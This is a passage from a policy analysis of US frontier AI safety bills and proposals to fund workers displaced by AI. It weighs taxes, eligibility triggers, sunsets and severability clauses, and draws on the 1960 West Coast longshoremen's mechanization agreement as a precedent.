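| FRONTIER Act, revised | Outside evaluation; stronger state laws stand | No aid in published accounts | Summary released November 19; no formal Republican sponsor |
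| MONITOR Act | Approval needed before a model's release | No aid in published accounts | Announced by Senator Adam Schiff on December 3 |
| SAFE AI Act | Government evaluators inside companies, binding standards | No aid in published accounts | Discussion draft; one Republican sponsor |
| Hawley–Blumenthal bill | Federal testing programme | No aid, but labour-market harm counts as an incident | In the Senate, no floor vote |

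Hashim and colleagues compare the revised FRONTIER Act, the MONITOR Act and the SAFE draft in some detail without mentioning any worker measure. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), from the Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, lists safety frameworks, incident reports, civil penalties and emergency powers for the SAFE bill, but no measures for workers. Summaries like these could leave out a small reporting requirement, but they would be unlikely to leave out a payment programme, which would cost far more than anything else in the bills.

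Most of the SAFE bill's requirements would start 18 months after enactment. The delay gives the government time to write standards and hire evaluators. It would also give Congress time to set up a worker programme if the sponsors added one.

The bill by Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal comes closest to treating job losses as a safety problem. It would create a testing programme at the Energy Department, and its list of harmful AI incidents includes serious damage to labour markets as well as loss of control over a system. Officials would therefore have to collect evidence on jobs, but the bill gives workers no money. A separate bill by Hawley and the Democrat Mark Warner would make companies report layoffs caused by AI.

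Senator Blackburn has taken the opposite approach and combined many subjects in one bill, which she wrote after leading the removal of the ban on state AI laws in 2025. It would override state laws on catastrophic AI risk but also protect children online and artists' voices and likenesses. According to her office, it would require frontier developers to manage catastrophic risk and report to the Department of Homeland Security. Another section would require certain companies and federal agencies to report how AI affects jobs. The bill would compensate the people who helped defeat the ban by giving them rules they want, which costs the Treasury much less than paying displaced workers.

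The administration has also begun regulating without Congress, as earlier presidents did with grain and chips. Hashim and colleagues say the MONITOR Act's approval requirement would in effect formalize current practice under Trump. A White House body called the SI Force has told frontier developers to hire outside safety auditors by December 31. If companies already face audits and approvals, a bill that writes them into law burdens the industry less and may need fewer concessions to pass. Regulating without Congress also gives supporters of worker aid fewer chances to withhold their votes.

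### Why these bills cannot settle the question

No AI bills allow a comparison like the one between the paired House votes on trade in 2001–02 and 2015, because no frontier AI bill has had a floor vote and none is known to have offered workers payments.

The failure of a particular bill is also weak evidence about whether worker funds help bills pass, because Congress enacts only about 2 per cent of the bills that members introduce. If a worker fund doubled a bill's chance of enactment from 2 to 4 per cent, the chance that one bill with a fund and one without would both fail would still be 0.98 × 0.96, or about 94 per cent. A researcher would need more than 1,000 bills of each kind to detect such a difference reliably, but there have been perhaps half a dozen serious frontier AI bills.

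The drafts show that Trahan and Obernolte were prepared to give up the workforce title but kept the preemption clause in a narrower form. They knew their colleagues' views better than any outsider, so this is mild evidence that they did not think studies and disclosures would win votes. They might have judged a programme that paid workers differently, though committee jurisdiction could have led them to drop that too.

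The sponsor lists also give some evidence about offering preemption as a concession to AI companies. The July version of FRONTIER would have given companies one national standard, and it had three Republican sponsors. The revised version would keep stronger state laws and so far has no Republican sponsors. But the election came between the two versions, and Democrats who were about to control Congress had less need to compromise. The SAFE draft would not override state laws, yet it attracted a Republican, Celeste Maloy of Utah, who praised it for leaving room for Utah's own safeguards. Roy and Blackburn also resisted a broad override, so offering preemption can lose a sponsor Republican votes as well as union support.

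California and New York both enacted frontier AI laws in 2025 with no compensation for displaced workers. In California, sponsors gained support by weakening the rule. Governor Gavin Newsom had vetoed a stricter bill in 2024 that would have required developers to be able to shut down their models, and the bill he signed dropped that requirement. Democrats controlled both legislatures, and neither state needs 60 per cent of its senate to end debate, so these laws are only limited evidence that Congress could pass frontier rules without worker aid.

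### Who wants the two issues joined

Few people have argued publicly for or against putting worker aid in a frontier AI bill, so positions mostly have to be inferred from what people ask for in return for supporting such a bill.

Unions have asked more often for power over how employers use AI than for compensation. In October 2025 the AFL-CIO published an AI agenda that called for stronger bargaining rights and limits on harmful uses of AI at work, along with training, and backed state legislation. A union that follows this agenda would want a bill's worker title to cover surveillance and automated firing, and might see a cash fund as a way to make layoffs easier. Their experience with TAA also gives union leaders reason to prefer rights they can enforce themselves over payments that depend on later Congresses.

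In October 2026, Politico reported that Anthropic had given lawmakers a draft bill that would override some state AI laws (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports*, 2026). Under the draft, the government could block a model only if it posed an imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, through a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a loss of control. Anthropic called these "sensible policies". A year earlier, it had included adjustment assistance for workers displaced by AI in a list of policy ideas about jobs, so the company has supported discussing both AI safety rules and worker assistance, but separately.

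OpenAI published a blueprint for federal regulation in June 2026. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) notes that the blueprint would give developers no blanket exemption from liability for severe harms, but sets no workable standard for that liability. The paper also warns that the proposed checks on new models would work only if the government's testing centre had enough staff and equipment. A worker fund that relied on yearly appropriations would compete with that centre for money. FRONTIER already lacked funding on the safety side, since Parshall found that the July bill provided no funds for the new Commerce official who would run the system.

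Safety groups have mostly concentrated on audits, emergency powers and state laws. Some supporters of FRONTIER valued its narrow scope. Samuel Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, praised it for regulating a handful of companies and leaving everyone else alone. A worker title would widen that scope. Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project complained that the June draft traded away state protections "for nothing in return". Her complaint suggests that better terms might have changed her mind, but she was talking about child safety, civil rights and consumer protection, so aid for workers might not have been what she wanted.

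Democrats have more reason than Republicans to combine AI safety rules with worker aid, because they already support the aid. Trahan spoke of AI's threat to the workforce when she released the June draft. Republican leaders have mostly warned against slowing the industry, and Johnson said that Congress should "not smother American innovation". Republicans who want AI rules have not publicly made worker payments a condition of their support.

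Solender reports that Representative Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, has privately proposed that House Democratic leaders create a bipartisan select committee on AI when they take control of the House. The committee could examine safety and jobs together, which existing committees find difficult. But select committees usually cannot send bills to the floor, so its proposals would probably have to go through Energy and Commerce for the AI rules and through other committees for the aid to workers.

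## Funding and eligibility terms that decide whether workers are paid

Some members of Congress have proposed money for workers displaced by AI, in bills separate from the safety bills. The best-known proposals of 2026 come from Democrats, so parts of them could reach a vote in the new Congress. A few legal terms would decide whether workers could rely on the money: whether Congress must vote on it every year, where it comes from, what a worker must prove, when the law ends, and what happens if a court strikes down part of it.

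### What makes a promise firm

An entitlement gives workers the firmest promise of payment. The law says that the government "shall" pay everyone who qualifies, the money is mandatory spending, and a person wrongly refused can sue, as some of the redwood workers did. A weaker law says that an official "may" spend money on some purpose, up to the amount Congress appropriates that year. The payments that Congress promised airline workers in 1978 depended on appropriations and were never made.

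The money can come from general revenue or from a dedicated levy, a tax whose proceeds go to one programme. A levy on tobacco companies paid for the whole quota buyout. But a levy only collects money, and a separate clause has to oblige the government to spend it. The spending clause matters more, as the federal fund for miners disabled by black lung disease shows. A coal tax has financed the fund since 1978. Congress let the tax rate fall by more than half in 2019 and again in 2022, when the fund was already deep in debt. The miners still got their benefits, because the law entitles them to the money and lets the fund borrow from the Treasury.

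A law can require workers to prove what caused their job loss, as trade adjustment assistance (TAA) did, or it can use a statistical trigger, such as the unemployment rate or a list of shrinking occupations. Requiring proof keeps the programme small and close to its purpose, but it is slower than using a trigger, which also lets in people whom AI never affected.

A sunset matters most when it applies to only one half of a bundled law. If the AI rule is permanent and the worker fund lasts five years, the fund's supporters will need a new bill in the fifth year, as TAA's supporters often did, and will have nothing left to trade for it. If both expire on the same day, each side needs the other's votes again, but the rule's supporters risk losing the rule.

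If judges strike down one part of a law, a severability clause preserves the rest, while an inseverability clause makes a linked part fall too. An inseverability clause binds judges but not Congress, which can repeal the worker fund and the clause in one vote. Sponsors who worry about later Congresses could instead make one half of the law conditional on the other. For instance, a federal override of state AI laws might apply only in years when the fund gets its full amount. AI companies want the override, so they would have a reason to lobby for the fund. Tying a safety rule to the fund in the same way would let the rule's opponents suspend it by blocking an appropriation.

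### Five proposals from 2026

Senator Mark Warner's text contains no safety rule and no severability clause of either kind. Published accounts of the other four describe taxes and worker programmes but mention no link to a safety rule.

| Sponsor | Source of the money | Test or trigger | What the money would buy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warner, July | Ending a tax break for AI data centres for five years | Labour-market indicators | Training, support services, grants to employers; wage insurance only in pilots |
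| Kelly, September | Taxes on AI and digital advertising, paid by the largest technology companies | Job loss through no fault of the worker, for the stronger safety net | Training, paid work that earns a credential, higher unemployment benefits |
| Casar, August | 2% of the value of tokens or 3% of AI revenue, whichever is more | Tax rates rise when unemployment passes 5% | Grants to create jobs, and some training |
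| Schatz, drafts in March | A progressive tax on AI companies' revenue | Unemployment above 5.5% for two quarters, in a second draft | State and local government jobs for people whose jobs have gone |
| Wyden, October | A data centre tax, in a separate proposal | 52 weeks of benefits at 8.5% unemployment | Longer unemployment benefits, an allowance for gig workers, income during retraining |

Warner's *National Workforce Transition Fund Act of 2026* (U.S. Senate, 2026) deals with the causation problem better than TAA did, because workers would not have to show that AI was the "sole or primary cause" of a job loss. The Labor Department would give priority to groups it identifies from unemployment claims, wage records, hiring trends and similar data. Those groups include recent graduates who face declining hiring, whom a layoff-based programme would miss.

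The bill's funding terms are much weaker. The Treasury would pay into the fund automatically every year, but the Labor Department could spend the money only "to the extent provided for by appropriation Acts". The bill says that the department "may" support training and other services, so priority would move a worker up the queue but give them no right to a payment. Anyone who takes a degree or credential course through the bill's state education grants would pay a third of the cost when they enrolled and another third if they dropped out. The bill sets a specific amount for only one use, $3 million for a study of labour-market data.

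The fund's income could also shrink quickly. Companies can now deduct the full cost of new data centre equipment from their taxable profits in the first year, a rule called bonus depreciation. Warner would make them spread the same deduction over several years, so the Treasury would collect more tax at first and less later. Suppose companies spend $100 billion a year on computer equipment, pay tax at 21 per cent, and deduct 20 per cent of the cost in the first year under the ordinary schedule. The Treasury would collect an extra $16.8 billion in the first year. In the second year it would collect the same extra amount on new equipment but $6.7 billion less on the previous year's, a net gain of about $10.1 billion. By the fifth year the net gain would be about $1.2 billion. Spending on data centres has been growing fast, which would keep the fund's income up, but a slump in construction would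 cut it off.

The tax change, the transfers and the department's authority to spend them all end five years after enactment. If the Treasury made each transfer on the anniversary, the fifth would arrive on the day the department lost its authority to use it. The bill requires a review of whether to continue, but the department could not submit it before the end of the fourth year, leaving Congress at most a year to act.

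Senator Mark Kelly of Arizona introduced the Make AI Work for Americans Act on September 24. It would create a trust fund for workers and communities, the AI Horizon Fund, which he first proposed in a 2025 plan. New taxes on the largest technology companies would finance worker programmes and higher unemployment benefits (Bramwell, 2026, *Tech Taxes Would Drive Sen. Mark Kelly’s Labor-Focused ‘AI Horizon Fund’*). Workers could rely on the fund only if its spending were mandatory, because money in a trust fund can sit there until Congress passes another law to release it, as Warner's bill shows.

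Senator Mark Kelly's bill has won praise from unions, which the safety bills have not. *Make AI Work for Americans Act* (2026), a document from his office, lists endorsements from Sean O'Brien of the Teamsters and Randi Weingarten of the American Federation of Teachers. Weingarten, who had given the June draft of the Great American AI Act a "hard no", welcomed Kelly's bill for taxing big technology companies and sending the money directly to workers, and for bringing labour "to the table". The two bills differ in too many ways to show that money would have changed her answer in June. Kelly, for example, was not asking her to accept an override of state laws. *Mark Kelly announces plan for AI regulation* (O'Sullivan, 2026) reports that Kelly also called for limits on AI when he announced the bill, but those limits are not necessarily in it.

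**Casar.** Representative Greg Casar of Texas has proposed a tax on large AI companies, according to Osmonbekov (2026), in *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs*. Each company would owe either 2 per cent of the value of the tokens its models process (tokens are the small pieces of text or other data by which companies meter AI use) or 3 per cent of its revenue from AI services and certain deals with affiliated companies, whichever is larger. A company with tokens worth $12 billion and such revenue of $10 billion would owe $300 million, because the tax on its tokens would be only $240 million. Charging the larger amount makes it harder for companies to avoid the tax by changing how customers pay.

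Those rates apply while unemployment is 5 per cent or less, and they rise as unemployment rises above that. PRIA's *AI Tax and Work Protection Act*, a summary of the bill, specifies the U-4 measure of unemployment, which adds people who have given up looking for work to the usual count. It also describes a trust fund that would receive all of the tax, with up to 20 per cent available for training. Most of the rest would go to a new Work Protection Administration, which would give grants for jobs in fields such as child care, housing and infrastructure. The jobs would last at least 30 hours a week and come with health cover and paid family leave. Grant recipients would choose whom to hire, so a displaced paralegal would have to compete for a job.

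Casar's bill doesn't require workers to show why they lost their jobs, but it makes some companies' tax depend on a similar question of cause. Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it without buying tokens from the developer. Representative Casar's *Casar Leads Introduction of New Bill To Protect Workers* (2026) explains that a company running a model this way pays the tax if it uses the model to reduce workforce costs. Tax officials would have to decide whether a company that hired fewer people did so because of the model.

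The tax is also meant to restrain AI a little. Casar wrote in The American Prospect that it should slow job losses as well as pay for new jobs. The more it slowed job losses, the less money it would raise for new jobs. The House sent the *AI Tax and Work Protection Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) to the Education and Workforce Committee and the Ways and Means Committee. Neither handles the FRONTIER Act, so combining the two bills would probably require the FRONTIER Act to go through both committees as well.

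According to an Axios report relayed in *AI Tax Coming* (Kumaresan, 2026), Senator Brian Schatz of Hawaii was preparing two drafts in March. One would place a "progressive non-deductible excise tax" on AI companies' revenue and help state and local governments hire displaced workers. The tax rate would rise with a company's revenue. Companies could not deduct the tax from their taxable profits, so each $100 of tax would cost them the full $100 instead of $79 at the present corporate rate.

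The second draft would start an automatic federal response if unemployment stayed above 5.5 per cent for two quarters in a row. Workers would not have to wait for Congress, but unemployment would have to stay high for at least six months first. A national rate can also miss mass job losses in one occupation. If unemployment stood at 4.5 per cent, about 1.7 million more people would have to be out of work to reach the threshold, so every translator in the country could lose their job without triggering the response.

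Senator Ron Wyden of Oregon introduced the Stability and Opportunity for Workers Act on October 23. It has the best chance of delivering money quickly because it would build on unemployment insurance, which already has offices, wage records and a simple eligibility test. Benefits could last 52 weeks when unemployment reached 8.5 per cent, compared with the usual maximum of 26, according to *Unemployment benefits would get boost under new bill linked to AI fears* (Blake, 2026). A jobseeker's allowance would cover gig workers and others whom unemployment insurance leaves out. People displaced by technological change could get up to 26 more weeks of benefits while they retrained. Officials would have to decide what counted as technological displacement only for this retraining benefit.

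Wyden has long wanted an automatic trigger. In a summary of an earlier bill, Senator Bennet (2025) argued that the emergency benefits Congress passed in March 2020 did nothing to prepare the system for the next recession. But the national unemployment rate has reached Wyden's 8.5 per cent threshold only twice since the mid-1980s, after the 2008 financial crisis and during the pandemic. If unemployment stayed at 6 per cent for a year, Casar's tax rates would rise and Schatz's response would begin, but workers would not qualify for Wyden's 52 weeks of benefits. If the bill used state rates, as the existing extended-benefit programme does, workers in the worst-hit states might qualify sooner.

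Wyden put the funding in a separate proposal from the benefits. *Wyden proposes new taxes on data centers* (Becker, 2026) reports that the proposal would end several tax breaks for data centres and add an excise tax at a low single-digit rate. A white paper from the Democratic staff of the Senate Finance Committee (2026) says the tax would provide a "consistent revenue stream" and fall mainly on the largest cloud companies. Separating the benefits from the tax makes them easier to pass if the tax proves unpopular, but it also lets Congress pass the tax and spend the money on something else.

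### The longshoremen's bargain of 1960

Private parties have made firmer deals than these. In October 1960 the International Longshoremen's and Warehousemen's Union signed the Mechanization and Modernization Agreement with the Pacific Maritime Association, which represented West Coast shipping companies and port employers. For about 25 years the union had used work rules to protect jobs. One limited most sling loads to 2,100 pounds. Others set the size of work gangs or required longshoremen to unload cargo from a truck's pallet and restack it on the dock. The union's leader, Harry Bridges, had concluded that mechanization was inevitable and that the union should sell the rules while they were still worth something.

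The employers won the right to drop most of these rules and bring in new equipment, so long as the work stayed safe and individual workers did not have to speed up. In return they promised not to lay off fully registered longshoremen and to pay $5 million a year into a fund for five and a half years. With $1.5 million collected under a 1959 interim deal, the fund came to $29 million.

The money had two main uses. A longshoreman with 25 years' service could collect $7,920 on retiring at 65, or retire as early as 62 and draw it as $220 a month until his pension began. The rest backed a guarantee of 35 hours' pay a week for fully registered men if mechanisation reduced their work. The guarantee did not cover work lost to a fall in trade, so it had its own causation test. Nobody ever had to apply the test, because cargo kept growing, helped later by shipments for the Vietnam War. When the agreement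 ended in 1966, the parties divided about $13 million of unspent money among the fully registered men, roughly $1,200 each.

The economist Paul Hartman, who studied the bargain in the 1960s, estimated that it saved employers several times what they paid. Men on the lower, "class B" register and casual workers had no claim on the fund, and neither did people who would have become longshoremen if the ports had kept hiring. A second agreement, for 1966 to 1971, raised the retirement payment to $13,000 and dropped the wage guarantee. Shipping containers were spreading quickly by then, and fear for their jobs helped lead longshoremen to strike for more than four months in 1971 and 1972. The settlement restored a wage guarantee.

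The employers kept their promise for several reasons. The payments and the new freedom to mechanise were in one contract and ended on the same date. The employers owed a fixed sum whatever happened to trade, and the register determined who was entitled to it. Most importantly, the union could stop the ports if the employers broke the promise, and the employers would need its consent again in 1966. Most workers whom AI displaces have no such register and no comparable power to stop work.

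The money was paid to get workers to accept a technology, whereas compensation in an AI safety bill would have to win support for restricting one. The nearest equivalent today would be a company or group of employers paying its staff for permission to hand some of their tasks to AI. A union could negotiate that without Congress, and might get better terms, but the deal would gain no votes for a restriction on AI developers.

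### What firm terms cost

Detailed funding terms are hard to adjust as AI changes. Warner's bill defines an AI data centre as one that uses at least 20 per cent of its capacity for AI and contains at least one graphics processing unit, which it describes as a circuit built for both image rendering and parallel computation. Google and others make AI chips that don't render images, and a data centre that used only those chips might argue that the tax change did not apply to it. A vaguer definition would let the Treasury keep up with the technology, but it would also let a hostile administration narrow the tax. Casar's bill has the same problem with tokens, because companies may stop selling AI by the token.

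Rigid terms can also lead to overspending, as they did in the Redwood programme, which presumed that the park had caused every covered layoff. Making workers prove the cause reduces that error but denies payment to some workers who should receive it. Suppose 1,000 people in a city lose their jobs, 300 of them because of AI. Officials who examine each case might approve 210 of the 300 and wrongly approve 70 of the other 700. If everyone in a listed occupation qualifies instead, the list might cover 270 of the 300 and 330 of the others.

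| | Displaced by AI and paid | Displaced by AI and refused | Paid, though AI was not the cause | Cost at $20,000 each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proof in each case | 210 | 90 | 70 | $5.6 million |
| Listed occupations | 270 | 30 | 330 | $12 million |

The list costs more than twice as much but misses only a third as many of the people the fund is meant to help. Whether paying the 330 is a mistake depends on the fund's purpose. A legislator who wants the same help for everyone who loses a job would not mind paying them, but might see no reason to tie the money to AI and prefer Wyden's approach of improving unemployment insurance for everyone.

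A firm source of money gives opponents something specific to attack. Leddy quotes several critics in *Experts unpack proliferating AI tax proposals*. Elena Patel and Tracy Gordon of the Brookings Institution warned that a tax aimed at AI "would likely do far less than its supporters hope", and preferred broader changes to the taxation of capital. Tax Foundation analysts argued that the Warner and Wyden proposals would push data centre investment abroad. Scott Lincicome of the Cato Institute also worried about driving data centres away, but wanted to end their subsidies because he expected companies to build them regardless. Warner might therefore find some support on the right for his way of raising revenue, though perhaps not for his spending.

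Weaker bills have found Republican sponsors more easily. Osmonbekov lists a bill from two Republican and two Democratic senators that would track AI layoffs and study a retraining programme. Osmonbekov also lists a House bill from one Republican and one Democrat that would give companies a tax credit for training their staff in AI. Neither bill taxes AI companies or entitles displaced workers to anything. A few bills can't establish a pattern, but these fit the record of Republican resistance to TAA.

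A levy could also slow a safety bill. A senator who added one would need to attach it to a House bill, as was done with the 2011 worker aid, and the tax committees would have to review the resulting bill.

An inseverability clause would also make the AI rule less likely to survive in court. Under such a clause, if judges strike down either the rule or the levy that pays the workers, both fall. Suppose each has an independent one in ten chance of being struck down. The rule then has a 90 per cent chance of surviving without the clause and an 81 per cent chance with it. Supporters of the rule would have little reason to accept that extra risk for the workers' sake unless the payment had brought them votes they could not get otherwise.
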